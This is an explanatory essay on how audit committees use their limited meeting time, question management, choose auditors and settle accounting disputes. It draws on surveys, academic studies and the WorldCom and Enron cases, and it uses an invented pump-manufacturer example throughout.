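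A committee can reasonably rely on a summary if its author gains nothing from a particular answer and someone would soon discover a mistake. A list of the company's bank balances usually qualifies, because the auditor can check it with the banks. The committee can also reasonably rely on specialists within their own field, such as an actuary on the cost of pensions, as long as management did not choose them for the answer they would give.

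Management's estimate of bad debts needs more caution, as do sales recorded just before a bonus deadline. The managers who prepare these figures may profit from them, and it may take years to learn whether the figures were right. The committee should rely on them only after someone has tested them against the records, preferably someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on those managers.

Relying on a summary stops being reasonable when the committee has a specific warning and does nothing about it. The warning may be that the auditor and the finance director give different reasons for the same number, or that the presenter cannot give an example of what the summary describes. Directors who keep relying on the summary might still escape liability, because gross negligence is a lenient standard, but they are no longer testing what management tells them.

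A committee can also check its summaries without reading all the underlying documents. At each meeting it could pick one line from one slide and ask internal audit to trace it back to the person who first recorded the facts. Most lines would be sound, but tracing the amber marker would lead to a sales clerk who remembers what her manager told her to do. If the committee picks the line after the papers have gone out, managers have a reason to write every line more carefully, because they cannot know which one will be checked.

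## Dividing the committee's hours

Tracing one line of a slide back to a sales clerk takes time, and an audit committee may have only a few hours each quarter for all its work. If presentations fill those hours, even expert and independent members will test very little of what they hear.

### How long committees meet

US law sets no minimum number of audit committee meetings. In *Characteristics Of Diligent Audit Committees*, Braswell, Daniels and colleagues (2012) note that the 1999 panel recommended at least four a year, but that Congress did not include a minimum in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. They also cite a 2002 study in which committees' own charters required an average of 3.31 meetings a year and the committees held 3.54. In their own data, which cover 2,715 company-years from 1998 to 2003, committees met more often after the Act.

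The earnings release now gives many audit committees a reason to meet more than four times a year. In a 2022 Deloitte survey, 48 percent of respondents said they discussed the release at the regular quarterly meeting, which suggests that many others held a separate meeting for it. A committee that holds a separate meeting every quarter meets eight times a year.

The Center for Audit Quality's *Audit Committee Practices Report*, a joint survey with Deloitte from autumn 2024, put the average quarterly meeting at 2 hours 28 minutes, or just under ten hours a year. In financial services, the average was 2 hours 36 minutes. Deloitte's summary of the newer fifth edition covers the quality of discussion but gives no average length. *Audit Committee Effectiveness* (DeZoort, Hermanson and colleagues, 2002) reports that in 2000 an association of directors recommended four half-day meetings a year,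 or about 16 hours if half a day is four hours.

The 2024 figure covers only the time set aside for a regular quarterly meeting. It leaves out telephone calls, the weekend a member spends reading and separate meetings on earnings, so a member's total hours must be higher. Most respondents served at companies worth more than $2 billion, and smaller companies may hold shorter meetings.

In the 2024 survey, 88 percent of members said they had enough time, although the average meeting was 16 minutes shorter than the year before. Committees may have become more efficient, or different people may have answered the survey. But a committee that approves whatever it receives needs little time, so some of the 12 percent who wanted more may have served on the more careful committees.

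The rest of the board hears much less. The chair's report to the full board lasts about 11 minutes on average, according to Deloitte's detailed results.

### An invented time budget

Suppose an audit committee meets eight times a year for two and a half hours each time, a total of 20 hours. Presentations take 60 percent of the time, which leaves eight hours for discussion. If the committee has ten subjects and treats them equally, each gets 48 minutes of discussion a year. These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which matter most.

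| Change to the example | Discussion per year | Discussion per subject |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| Ten meetings instead of eight | 10 hours | 60 minutes |
| Meetings of three hours | 9 hours 36 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Eight subjects instead of ten | 8 hours | 60 minutes |
| Presentations take a third of the time | 13 hours 20 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Presentations take 80 percent of the time | 4 hours | 24 minutes |
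| Four of the eight meetings last only one hour | 5 hours 36 minutes | 34 minutes |

Shortening the presentations has the largest effect. They take up more time than discussion, so cutting them by a tenth gives the committee 15 percent more discussion, whereas holding a tenth more meetings gives only 10 percent more. The Center for Audit Quality suggests that presenters use about a third of their time for prepared remarks and leave the rest for discussion. That would allow 80 minutes of discussion per subject. To get as much by adding meetings, the committee would have to meet more than 13 times a year.

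Shorter presentations work only if members have read the papers. The directors whose views Morrison summarizes want presenters to assume that members have done so. But 18 percent of respondents to the 2024 survey chose better preparation by members as a way to improve meetings. Members who haven't read the papers may learn more from a dull presentation than from a discussion they can't follow.

The example's least realistic assumption is that every subject gets equal time. In Deloitte's 2022 survey, 62 percent of respondents spent between 30 and 90 minutes discussing the earnings release. If our committee spends an hour each quarter discussing the accounts and the release, that uses four of its eight hours and leaves about 27 minutes a year for each of the other nine subjects.

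A committee that takes up such a subject every quarter has less than seven minutes for it each time. That is long enough for a question and a reassuring answer, but probably not for a follow-up that requires someone to check the records. In the 2024 survey, 76 percent of committees responsible for legal and regulatory compliance had it on the agenda every quarter. For some subjects, a committee would do better to spend all 27 minutes at one meeting and rely on short written updates at the others, as long as it returns to the subject early if something goes wrong.

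Some chairs have considered adding a member to cope with a growing agenda, according to Tapestry Networks (2026). A new member can bring knowledge the committee lacks and talk to managers between meetings, but doesn't make the meetings longer. If managers' answers take up half of the original 48 minutes, four members have six minutes each per subject per year. Adding a fifth reduces that to less than five minutes each.

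The number of meetings may also change for reasons unrelated to the committee. The Center for Audit Quality (2026) describes an SEC proposal to let companies publish one semiannual and one annual report instead of reporting every quarter. A committee at such a company could spend less time on the accounts and more on neglected subjects. But if it dropped two of its eight meetings, discussion in our original example would fall from 48 minutes per subject to 36.

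### Time spent on internal control

Committees also have to divide their time within a subject. For *How U.S. audit committees oversee internal control over financial reporting*, Andrea Weickgenannt, Dana Hermanson and Vineeta Sharma asked committee members how they oversee the controls meant to keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. Members spent the most time on monitoring activities (checking whether controls work) and on the control environment, which includes a company's ethical standards and lines of responsibility. They spent the least time on information and communication, and on control activities related to revenue.

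Our invented subsidiary, which recorded sales before customers had accepted the goods, had problems in the two areas that got the least time. A rule that staff must see a signed acceptance form before they record a sale is a control activity. The lack of space on the reporting form for the manager's instruction was a failure of information and communication.

Even so, committees may be right to spend little time on these areas. Members cannot check individual sales, and if internal audit tests the revenue controls and reports the results, the committee oversees those controls through its monitoring. The division of time is a problem when the monitoring reports are too general to show which controls failed. A committee could then spend an hour a year on monitoring without learning that a sales office had ignored the acceptance rule.

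Weickgenannt and colleagues found both substantive and ceremonial practices, and the two can take the same amount of time. A committee with ten minutes for control weaknesses could hear how many are open and how many management has closed since the last meeting. Or it could pick one, ask who can override the control, and tell internal audit to test the last week's sales before the company publishes its results. A survey that measured only minutes would record the same result for both.

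Members reported more extensive oversight if they were older, had experience of internal audit, or served at larger or regulated companies. Certified public accountants reported less, which is surprising because other researchers have linked accounting expertise to better accounts. Accountants may understand controls faster, have a stricter idea of what counts as oversight, or trust familiar procedures too readily. The survey gives little reason to keep accountants off audit committees, because the researchers describe this part of their analysis as exploratory and the members were reporting on their own committees.

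### WorldCom

Directors of the US telephone company WorldCom spent very little time on some very large decisions. Between 1999 and 2002 its executives made more than $9 billion in false or unsupported accounting entries. The company filed for bankruptcy in July 2002, and its board appointed three new directors to investigate.

Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers (2003), in *Report of Investigation*, concluded that the old board did not appear to have known of the fraud or received information that should have alerted it. But they found that the board was so passive, and relied so heavily on the chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, and the finance director, Scott Sullivan, that it "had little opportunity to learn of the fraud". The investigators could not interview Ebbers, Sullivan or the external auditor, Arthur Andersen. They were also directors of a company that was trying to break with its past,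 which gave them some reason to blame their predecessors. This possible bias is less of a worry because they concluded that the old board did not appear to have known of the fraud.

Richard Thornburgh, a court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, separately investigated WorldCom. According to *Picture emerges of silence that crippled WorldCom*, a newspaper article on his report, the board took 20 minutes, with no written materials, to approve a complex deal with the technology company EDS that included the sale of a business for $1.65 billion. The board approved the $6 billion purchase of Intermedia Communications at a 35-minute meeting, and some directors had less than two hours' notice of the meeting. These were full-board decisions about deals, so they are only indirect evidence of how the audit committee used its time, but they suggest that WorldCom's directors were not used to delaying management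 with questions.

Longer meetings would not necessarily have exposed the fraud. Its main purpose was to make WorldCom's line costs, the costs of carrying calls and data, look like about 42 percent of revenue when they were often more than 50 percent. Executives first did this by drawing down money set aside for expected bills. When no large sums were left, they recorded ordinary running costs as assets. With another two hours, an audit committee might have asked how the ratio could stay so steady during an industry downturn, but the question would have gone to Sullivan, who was directing the false entries.

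The committee would have gained more from spending time with people who worked under Sullivan. Employees in several accounting groups knew or suspected that entries were wrong, but believed they would lose their jobs if they objected forcefully. WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the false assets in the spring of 2002, when they reviewed the company's capital spending. They continued even though Sullivan, to whom they partly reported, discouraged them.

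Once the audit committee learned of the problem, it promptly had it investigated. After Sullivan failed to justify the accounting, the board dismissed him. The members were evidently willing to act on a problem brought to them. But the problems that mattered at WorldCom were the ones management wanted to hide, and a committee that uses all its time on what management presents has none left to look for them.

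### Why researchers count meetings

Researchers often use the published number of meetings as a proxy for diligence, which DeZoort and colleagues define as members' willingness to work together to prepare, ask questions and pursue answers.

The proxy has some value. Braswell and colleagues review studies in which companies with more active committees were less likely to face SEC sanctions or managed their earnings less. A committee that meets once a year can hardly keep up with quarterly accounts, however diligent its members are.

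Above that minimum, the number of meetings is much harder to interpret. Braswell and colleagues found that committees with financial experts met more often, which fits the idea that diligent committees hold more meetings. But committees with longer-serving members met less often. The researchers suggest that members who know the company well can oversee it in fewer meetings. Members who have grown comfortable with management would also meet less often, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the number of meetings alone. Only about a fifth of the committees in the sample met more often than the full board, so many may have met when the directors were already gathered.

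Committees can also meet more often after something has gone wrong. A committee that discovers false sales may have to hire lawyers, question executives and review corrected accounts, perhaps meeting every week. If a researcher compares meetings and accounting errors in the same year, the busiest committees may belong to the companies with the worst errors. Counting meetings from before the errors began helps, but members may already have been meeting more often because they suspected a problem. The threat of lawsuits may have a similar effect. A US study that Braswell and colleagues cite found that companies at greater risk of litigation held more audit committee meetings, although a New Zealand study found the opposite.

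Counting meetings also leaves out the calls between chairs and auditors that the chairs interviewed by the PCAOB valued highly, and it treats a 20-minute call to approve an earnings release as equal to an afternoon spent on the accounts. Paul Collier and Alan Gregory partly avoided this problem in a study of UK companies by measuring the hours that committees spent in meetings. Hours are a better measure, but they include time spent on presentations. In our invented budget, each meeting lasts two and a half hours. A committee that meets eight times a year and spends 80 percent of its time on presentations has four hours for discussion. A committee that meets four times a year but limits presentations to a third of its time has 6 hours 40 minutes. A researcher who counted meetings or hours would conclude that the first committee was twice as diligent.

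## Questioning management in the meeting, in private and between meetings

Shorter presentations give an audit committee more time for discussion, but the committee learns little if its members ask the wrong questions. Some questions test management's claims, while others mainly show the people in the room and later readers of the minutes that the committee was diligent.

### Testing one estimate

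Suppose a company makes industrial pumps and repairs any that fail under warranty. Each year it estimates what the repairs will cost and subtracts the amount from its profit. Last year it sold 100,000 pumps and expected 8 percent of them to fail, at $3,000 a repair, so it set aside $24 million. This year it sold 120,000 pumps, but the finance director has lowered the expected failure rate to 5 percent, so the estimate has fallen to $18 million.

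At an audit committee meeting, one member asks whether management is comfortable with the warranty estimate. The finance director says that it is, that her team went through the estimate carefully, and that the external auditor agrees. The member thanks her. The minutes can record that the committee discussed the estimate, although the finance director would have given the same answer about almost any number.

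A second member asks why the failure rate fell, and the finance director says the company fitted a better seal. The member asks how many of this year's pumps have it. About half, the finance director says, because the factory only changed over in July. But her estimate applies the lower rate to all 120,000 pumps. If the 60,000 pumps with the old seal still fail at 8 percent, the repairs will cost $23.4 million, which is $5.4 million more than she estimated.

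The second member didn't need accounting training to find this out. He asked for a reason, then asked about something the reason depended on. If the finance director had replied that every pump had the new seal, internal audit could have checked this against the factory's records. If the records had confirmed it, the estimate would have stayed at $18 million, and the committee would have had a better reason to accept it.

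Tone is a poor guide to whether a question tests anything. A member who demands to know whether management seriously believes an estimate will learn no more than one who asks the same question politely. A follow-up is usually harder to ask than a first question, which everyone expects, because it implies that the first answer was not good enough.

### Questioning as performance

Members may also ask questions for reasons that have little to do with the answers. *The role of the audit committee within the UK framework* (Spira, 1998), a doctoral thesis based on interviews with people involved in audit committees at large UK companies, describes questioning as a performance through which members show their independence. When management answers satisfactorily, everyone can agree that the matter is in order, and the committee passes this reassurance on to the board.

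Spira distinguishes three levels of question. Management expects first-level questions and may already have answered them in the papers. It also expects second-level questions but has not prepared the answers, which are easy to find. Third-level questions surprise management, and answering them takes thought and perhaps more research. The question about how many pumps had the new seal was probably at the third level, because otherwise the finance director would have corrected her estimate before the meeting.

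Some of Spira's interviewees regretted that committee members asked so few searching questions. Two internal auditors said they had sometimes managed the whole process themselves. One had identified the problem and the solution for the committee, and the other thought that internal audit had found a solution before the members asked. Solving these problems may have helped the companies, but the committees learned only about problems that others chose to show them.

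Executives do not always dislike hard questions. One finance director spoke proudly of a previous company whose audit committee had been much tougher and had included several famous businessmen. Spira suggests that satisfying such people improves the reputation of everyone involved. However, a finance director may most enjoy the difficult questions that she can already answer.

The performance can also give the other members an excuse to stay quiet. One non-executive director complained that people did not read their papers or ask follow-up questions, and praised a colleague who gave management a hard time. Spira thinks directors tolerate such a colleague because they are reassured that someone will raise the awkward points. But if he misses one, the others may take his silence to mean that all is well.

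One of the most persistent questioners described in the interviews was an audit committee chair who would fail many tests of independence because he had been the company's finance director. A shareholder group had criticized him for this. An internal auditor said that he worried at issues "like a dog with a bone" and caused considerable tension in meetings. He probably knew from experience where to look. But he had also helped to set up the company's controls, and he may have found it harder to question his own earlier decisions.

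Spira's interviews do not show that questioning is only a performance. A member who wants to look independent may still ask about the seals, and would look more independent for doing so. But a well-phrased question with no follow-up can earn the member much of the same credit for less work.

Research on Canadian committees is more favorable to the members. Brennan and Kirwan report that Gendron and his co-authors thought the meetings were more than rituals. This research would count against Spira's account only if it showed that people believe in a committee because it tests management's claims, and not only because it reassures them. In 2004, Gendron, Bédard and Gosselin published a field study of committees they described as "effective", in quotation marks. Such a study can show how respected committees work, but not how they differ from weak ones.

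### What directors did in 402 meetings

Minutes can show how often directors go beyond asking a question and listening to the answer. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, analyzed the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a large stake. Their 2011 working paper describes the data. Each company supplied a year of minutes from between 2007 and 2009, which together covered 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 items. The minutes recorded what each person said, with no sensitive passages removed.

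On average across the companies, directors departed fully or partly from the chief executive's proposal in 2.5 percent of their decisions and did not vote unanimously in 3.3 percent. They asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of items and took some initiative on 8.1 percent. Management offered them a choice between two or more options in only 1 percent of decisions.

These directors look passive if we count items, but in 63 percent of meetings they asked for more information, took an initiative, or declined to follow the chief executive's proposal in full. They look fairly active when we count meetings because a meeting had about six items on average, and one request was enough to make the whole meeting count as active.

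Directors were more active on the subjects closest to an audit committee's work. They asked for more information on 26 percent of the 273 items about audits, compared with 11 percent of all items, and took an initiative on about one in six of the audit items. They were also more likely to ask for information, and to depart from the chief executive's proposal, in committee meetings than in meetings of the full board. In Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's statistical analysis, directors made fewer requests and took fewer initiatives when a larger share of those at the meeting were outside directors. Outside directors may know too little about a company to see what is missing from the papers they are given, which would also help explain why a former finance director questioned management so persistently.

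The counts do not measure how much an action mattered. For example, one board spent two meetings working out which employees should get company cars, and what kind. The researchers classed this as a major initiative. A request for the evidence behind an accounting estimate might matter far more to shareholders, but it would count the same as any other request.

Two of the companies show how much a follow-up question can matter. At both, the chief executive asked the board to approve an expensive early retirement plan, and a director asked about the cost. The first chief executive gave a total without explaining which costs it included or what it assumed, and the board approved the plan almost at once. The second gave a detailed breakdown of direct and indirect costs. His board still wanted to know how the company would choose who could retire and what kinds of employees would replace them,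 and it approved the plan only after getting the answers at its next meeting. Because both boards approved their plans, a record of votes would not show how differently they had questioned management.

Votes also don't show the arguments that directors lost or abandoned. Directors often disagreed before a vote and then voted with the majority. At two companies, the board thought the proposed annual budget was far too high. One board made the chief executive prepare a new budget with large cuts. At the other, the chief executive said he regarded the board's intervention as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his original budget because it was unwilling to risk a fight with him.

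How far these results apply elsewhere is unclear. Government ministers appointed the directors, who were paid at most a few hundred dollars a meeting and did not depend on good performance to keep their seats. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect better-paid directors at private companies to be more active. But the directors in this study did not owe their seats to the chief executive, which should have made it easier to disagree. The chief executives attended nearly all the meetings, including committee meetings, so we can learn little from the minutes about what directors ask when management is out of the room.

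### Enron's audit committee

Private sessions are supposed to let the external auditor and committee members speak freely without executives present. The auditor may not want to contradict the finance director to her face, and members may not want to reveal that they doubt her. If the committee holds a private session at every meeting, nobody has to explain why executives are being asked to leave. But the auditor still has to be willing to talk, and members have to ask about something more specific than the auditor's general impression.

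The audit committee of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, offered its auditor such sessions. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) describes a well-qualified committee. Its chair, Robert Jaedicke, was a former accounting professor and dean emeritus of Stanford's business school. Another member, John Wakeham, was a chartered accountant who chaired an audit committee elsewhere. Only one of the six members in 2001 seemed to have limited familiarity with complex accounting.

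On February 7, 1999, Enron's audit committee met for about 90 minutes in London, during a company trip to inspect operations in England and India. Enron's two most senior executives, Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, attended, along with four representatives of its external auditor, Arthur Andersen. David Duncan, who led Andersen's work for Enron, went through the 1998 accounts and then a one-page risk profile. The profile listed four accounting issues, including "highly structured transactions", each with at least one "H" rating for high risk.

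Duncan's own copy, which the members did not receive, was more alarming. It listed nine accounting practices and carried a handwritten note that Andersen supported them all, but that many "push limits" and others might take a different view. A colleague of Duncan's said through a lawyer that Duncan and others had discussed the note's contents with the members. Jaedicke testified that he had known Enron's transactions were high-risk and innovative but did not recall hearing that its accounting pushed limits.

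Even if Jaedicke's memory was right, the members had a page of high-risk ratings in front of them. According to the subcommittee, none of them objected, asked for a second opinion or demanded more cautious accounting. Andersen did not recommend any change either. It gave the committee similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001.

Auditors use high-risk ratings to decide where to work hardest. A company that enters new kinds of business will often lack clear accounting rules to follow, so a high rating does not mean that its accounting is wrong. But the committee should have followed up on Enron's ratings. A member could have chosen one transaction and asked how much lower Enron's profit would be under the most cautious reasonable treatment. If the difference had been large, the committee would have had grounds to bring in another accounting firm.

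The private sessions did not help much. Jaedicke testified that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the transactions, even without executives present, Andersen usually said it was comfortable with them. He also said that Enron had paid Andersen large fees to take part in the transactions from the beginning, so that the accounting would be right. The committee was therefore asking Andersen to judge work on which it had already advised. An auditor who is asked how it feels can also easily give a reassuring answer that nobody can check.

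Andersen was less comfortable in its own meetings. Its internal reviews for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the highest category of client risk. On February 5, 2001, 14 of its senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed the conflict of interest of Enron's finance director, Andrew Fastow, who ran investment funds that did business with the company, and decided to keep the client. Andersen presented to the audit committee again one week later. The directors the subcommittee interviewed could not recall Andersen ever objecting to a particular transaction or accounting practice.

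At that meeting, a member could have asked in private whether Andersen had considered dropping Enron, and why. Andersen might have refused to answer or given a misleading reply, but a truthful answer would have required more than saying that it was comfortable.

Enron's directors rejected the subcommittee's criticism. They said they had reasonably relied on management, Andersen and the company's lawyers, and one testified that the board had asked probing questions. The Irish Times' *Senate report highly critical of Enron board* quotes Jaedicke as saying the board had "no cause for suspicion until it was too late". The subcommittee accepted that management had sometimes misled the board, but found no evidence that the board had asked such questions.

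Both accounts call for caution. The subcommittee was writing after Enron's bankruptcy, when a page of ratings looked more alarming than it would have before. Andersen, which faced a criminal trial in 2002, had an interest in saying that it had given clear warnings, and the directors had their own reputations to protect. However, the one-page risk profile survives, and it is difficult to reconcile with Jaedicke's remark. WorldCom's directors apparently received no information that should have alerted them to its fraud, but Enron's audit committee received several warnings and seems to have taken the auditor's approval as sufficient.

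### Challenge outside the meeting

An audit committee can be quiet in a meeting because it has already challenged management in private. The committee's chair might have telephoned the pump company's finance director a week earlier, asked about the seals, and had the estimate corrected. At the meeting, members would see a clearly explained figure of $23.4 million and have little to say, and an observer might mistake them for a passive committee.

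Some research suggests that this is common. Turley and Zaman's *Audit committee effectiveness* (2007) reports a case study based on direct contact with an audit committee's chair, auditors, internal auditors and senior managers. It found that the committee had its most significant effects outside its formal structures and processes. People in the company used the committee as a threat, an ally and an arbiter. At the pump company, for example, the external auditor could warn the finance director that the committee would ask about the failure rate, or internal audit could ask the committee to help it get the factory's records. Either could affect the estimate without the committee discussing it.

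Turley and Zaman also suggest that a committee may have its greatest effect in unusual situations. If so, researchers who study a year of routine meetings may miss them. A case study can show that informal influence is important, but not how many committees have it. Managers can also use a committee against each other in disputes, and its influence may then serve whichever manager spoke to the chair first.

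Directors at one of the Israeli companies challenged their chief executive in a way that outsiders could not have seen. He was good at starting projects but bad at running daily operations, and when the operating figures worsened, he stopped reporting them to the board. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so several times. He found a position elsewhere, and the company publicly thanked him for his contribution. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach learned what had happened from short interviews with directors.

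Private challenge can also leave shareholders without information they need. A director Spira interviewed had resigned from another company's board because matters came out in the audit committee that the board should have heard about earlier. He kept his reasons quiet because he feared a public row would make the share price collapse. His resignation may have put pressure on the company's dominant chairman, but investors who kept their shares did not learn why he had left.

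Even the other committee members may not know what the chair has done. One chair told Spira that he went through the accounting judgments before each meeting, while the other members probably just leafed through the papers and turned up. Such a committee depends heavily on one person, and his colleagues cannot tell whether he challenged the finance director or only listened to her.

A real challenge should usually leave some trace, though not necessarily in the minutes. If the chair persuaded the finance director to correct the warranty estimate, a draft from before the call will show $18 million and a later one $23.4 million. If the finance director instead persuaded the chair that $18 million was right, she probably used evidence he could show to others, such as factory records or early claims on the new pumps. The chair might also have asked internal audit for an extra test, which would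 appear in its files. He could also write the other members a short note in a few minutes, saying what he asked and what changed.

A committee can influence an estimate without leaving a correction to find. A finance director who expects the chair to ask about the seals may get the estimate right in her first draft. Her staff may remember that she told them to prepare for the question, and the chair may have made her change a figure in an earlier year. If nobody can point to either, or to any altered draft or additional test, the only evidence that the committee challenged management in private is its own word.

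Enron's directors could not have relied heavily on this defense. They told the subcommittee that they had very little contact with one another, or with Enron and Andersen staff, between meetings until October 2001, two months before the bankruptcy.

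## Hiring the auditor and settling accounting disputes

When an audit committee works in private, its claims of influence are hard to verify. They are easiest to check in two tasks where US law gives the committee the decision: appointing and paying the external auditor, and resolving disagreements between the auditor and management over financial reporting. Management traditionally hired and fired auditors, as the SEC Historical Society's *The Center for Audit Quality Gallery on Corporate Governance* notes. Congress gave that power to audit committees in 2002, so executives who still hire and fire auditors are making a decision that legally belongs to the committee.

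Who hires the auditor can affect how accounting disputes are settled. An auditor who expects the finance director to decide whether the audit firm keeps the job has a reason to give way when the two disagree about the accounts.

### How a company changes its auditor

*The Auditor Selection Process* (Vandennieuwenhuysen, 2024) draws on 91 studies and divides a change of auditor into four steps: planning, written proposals, presentations by the bidders, and a final deliberation. Planning can begin up to two years ahead, and the bidding usually takes about three months.

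If the pump company from the warranty example followed professional guidance, its audit committee would run all four steps and managers would only advise. The committee would decide what it wanted from an auditor before seeing any bids, and choose which firms to invite. Bidders would meet committee members as well as managers. Every member would attend the presentations, and could ask the proposed lead partner about the last time he refused a client something. Before agreeing on a fee, the committee would ask what work the auditor would drop if the fee were lower. Many US companies also ask shareholders to ratify the choice, but usually only 2 or 3 percent vote against it.

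The finance director could take over each of these steps without breaking any rule. She might leave a firm off the shortlist because it has too few staff near the factory, which may be true, or because its partner was stubborn at her last company. She can rule a firm out years ahead by buying consulting from it, since independence rules stop a firm from auditing its own work. If she is the bidders' only contact, she decides what they see and whom they meet, and they will probably write their proposals to suit her. She can negotiate the fee alone and then bring the committee one firm at one price, shortly before the audit has to start.

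Managers need a say in choosing the auditor because they work with the auditors every day and know whether the junior staff were competent and whether the partner turned up. Directors who choose without this knowledge may rely on less reliable signs of quality. According to one study in Vandennieuwenhuysen's review, committees whose members had never worked for a Big Four accounting firm were more likely to hire physically attractive audit partners.

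### One company from the inside

Fiolleau, Hoang and colleagues (2013), in *How Do Regulatory Reforms to Enhance Auditor Independence Work in Practice?*, observed one company as it chose an auditor. The rotation of its audit partner had prompted the company to ask for bids, and it changed audit firms. Recent legislation gave the decision to the audit committee, but the committee delegated it to management.

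The bidders seem to have understood this from the start. As Vandennieuwenhuysen retells the case, a vice president of finance was the single point of contact and passed information between the bidders and the selection committee. The four largest firms all bid, offered to relocate staff, and chose teams to suit the finance director. The firms that did not already have the job brought their national chief executives to the presentations. The audit committee's chair also met every bidder, but used the meetings to give them insights about the finance director.

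The members of this committee saw their role as monitoring the selection process, and they left management to drive it. They would still have looked busy to an outsider, because all of them attended the presentations and the chair spoke to the bidders' references about how particular partners worked. The company could truthfully have told shareholders that the committee oversaw the selection from beginning to end.

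The company had said that it was looking for expertise and that a lower fee was not its priority, but it chose the lowest bid. Management and the committee could see no difference in expertise between the bidders, and price is a reasonable way to choose between firms that look equal. It is more worrying that the bidders competed to show how responsive they would be to the people whose accounts they wanted to audit. The winner had no reason to think that responsiveness would stop mattering once the audit began.

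We can't tell from a single case how often committees leave the decision to others. But Fiolleau and colleagues did not have to rely on what directors remembered or wished they had done, which is the main weakness of interviews.

### Eight Dutch companies

EU rules help audit committees more than US law does. They require large listed companies to change audit firms periodically, and the committee is supposed to lead a selection based on transparent criteria. Vandennieuwenhuysen and co-authors studied how eight large Dutch companies chose auditors around 2019 to 2022. They interviewed 29 managers, committee members and audit partners, and read documents such as requests for proposals and scorecards.

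Management still had the most influence over the choice of auditor. Several companies scored the bidders, but they used the scores more to show that the process had been proper than to make the decision. The decision depended largely on personal fit and gut feeling. Committees that trusted management mostly followed its opinion. At one highly visible company, the committee overruled management because it worried about the reputation of management's preferred auditor.

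That refusal shows the committee had real power at one of the eight companies. We cannot tell whether the other committees did, because their members may have sincerely agreed with management. Their main criteria were surprisingly similar to management's, and they too wanted an auditor who would get on well with the finance staff. Giving such directors more legal power would probably not change which firm they chose.

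Vandennieuwenhuysen partly defends this preference. Managers and auditors have to cooperate to produce accurate accounts, and an auditor whom nobody talks to will find less evidence. That is fair, but the review also describes an experiment in which auditors who could interact informally with management put in less effort and were less skeptical of its explanations. Managers can value a good relationship because it gives the auditor information or because it discourages questions, and they will describe either to the committee as "fit".

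Regulators in South Korea went further and chose the auditors themselves for companies they considered problematic. Profits at those companies depended less on managers' discretion, as measured by accruals. But the companies also knew that a regulator was watching them, so the choice of auditor may not fully explain the difference. Management often controls the hiring of auditors, but not always. In the United States, one study found that audit committees of investment companies had a substantial role in hiring and keeping auditors, while those of other public companies did much less.

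### Who sets the fee

A lower audit fee saves the company money but can mean that the auditor does less testing. Beck and Mauldin (2014), in *Who's Really in Charge?*, studied the recession of 2008–09 because they thought it had set finance directors and audit committees against each other. Finance directors wanted to cut costs, while committees had reason to pay for more work because companies were more likely to fail and managers were under more pressure to make profits look better.

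Accounting Today's *Audit Committees Found to Have Little Influence on Audit Fees* describes a study comparing audit fees in 2006–07 with those in 2008–09, using 9,214 company-years of data. The researchers measured power mainly by length of service. They ranked each finance director's years at the company against those of other finance directors, and each committee's average years on the board against those of other committees, then sorted both rankings into quartiles.

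Fees fell by 4 percent on average, or $80,000 on an audit that had cost $2 million. The reduction doubled where the finance director ranked two quartiles above the committee and disappeared where the committee ranked two quartiles above the finance director. The chief executive's length of service did not affect this balance, even though chief executives can strongly influence who sits on the committee. The pattern was similar whether clients had a lot of bargaining power over their auditors or only a little.

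Beck and Mauldin found that finance directors and audit committees each influenced fees mainly when the other was weak, so some committees must have had a good deal of influence. This supports a more balanced conclusion than Mauldin's, which was that in many companies the finance director still "calls the shots". The study also ranked finance directors only against one another, so it cannot show whether the typical finance director is stronger than the typical committee. The average fee cut of 4 percent might suggest that finance directors won more often, but a shrinking company may also need a smaller audit.

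Length of service is an imperfect measure of power. A finance director who has been at a company for 15 years may have built reliable controls that make the audit cheaper. Long-serving directors may have grown comfortable with management, but if anything that makes the result more impressive, because they should have been less inclined to resist a cut. The study does not show that anyone on these committees negotiated. Auditors may have asked for more money where they expected the committee to support them, or finance directors may have asked for smaller cuts.

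### What auditors said in 2000 and 2006

In *Corporate Governance and the Audit Process*, Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright (2002) examined how boards and audit committees affected the work of auditors, who had little professional guidance on the subject. They collected their evidence from auditors in 2000. In 2006, four years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act passed, they interviewed 30 managers and partners at three of the four largest accounting firms for their 2010 study.

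The auditors had often found committees passive and ritualistic before the Act, but by 2006 described them as aggressive questioners. They also met with committees more than six times a year on average, up from two or three times in 2000.

The auditors reported much less change in who hired them. Management was still the driving force in appointing and dismissing auditors. One auditor said that the firm readily acknowledged the committee's responsibility in its engagement letters, so a researcher who read only the letters would have concluded that the law was working. Some auditors thought that chief executives had become more involved since the Act because they had realized how much an audit firm could affect their business. If so, the reform had an awkward side effect, since stricter audits gave executives more reason to care about who did them.

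Auditors who worked under the new law had some reason to exaggerate how bad things were before it. The number of meetings more than doubled, however, and that is harder to exaggerate than diligence. The auditors' remarks about hiring also seem credible, since the 21 partners in the newest study still said that management often had the most influence. In its summary of that study, the American Accounting Association distinguishes "formal authority" from "practical influence", and the committee seems to have gained far more formal authority than practical influence.

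### How a dispute reaches the committee

In 2006, about half the auditors said that discussions with audit committees did not help resolve their disputes with management. Often the auditor and management had already reached a settlement by the time they brought the dispute to the committee.

The pump company's finance director and external auditor might disagree about how to record sales of a new product, a pump sold with five years of maintenance at a single price. The finance director wants to record all $10 million of revenue this year. The auditor thinks $4 million of it is for maintenance and should be recorded in later years.

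If the committee were in charge, the auditor would tell the committee's chair as soon as it was clear that the auditor and the finance director could not agree. Both would explain their positions in writing. The committee would question them together, then meet the auditor privately, and it might ask another accounting firm for a second opinion. It could then make the finance director accept the auditor's figure, but it could not make the auditor accept hers, because the auditor has to give its own opinion on the accounts.

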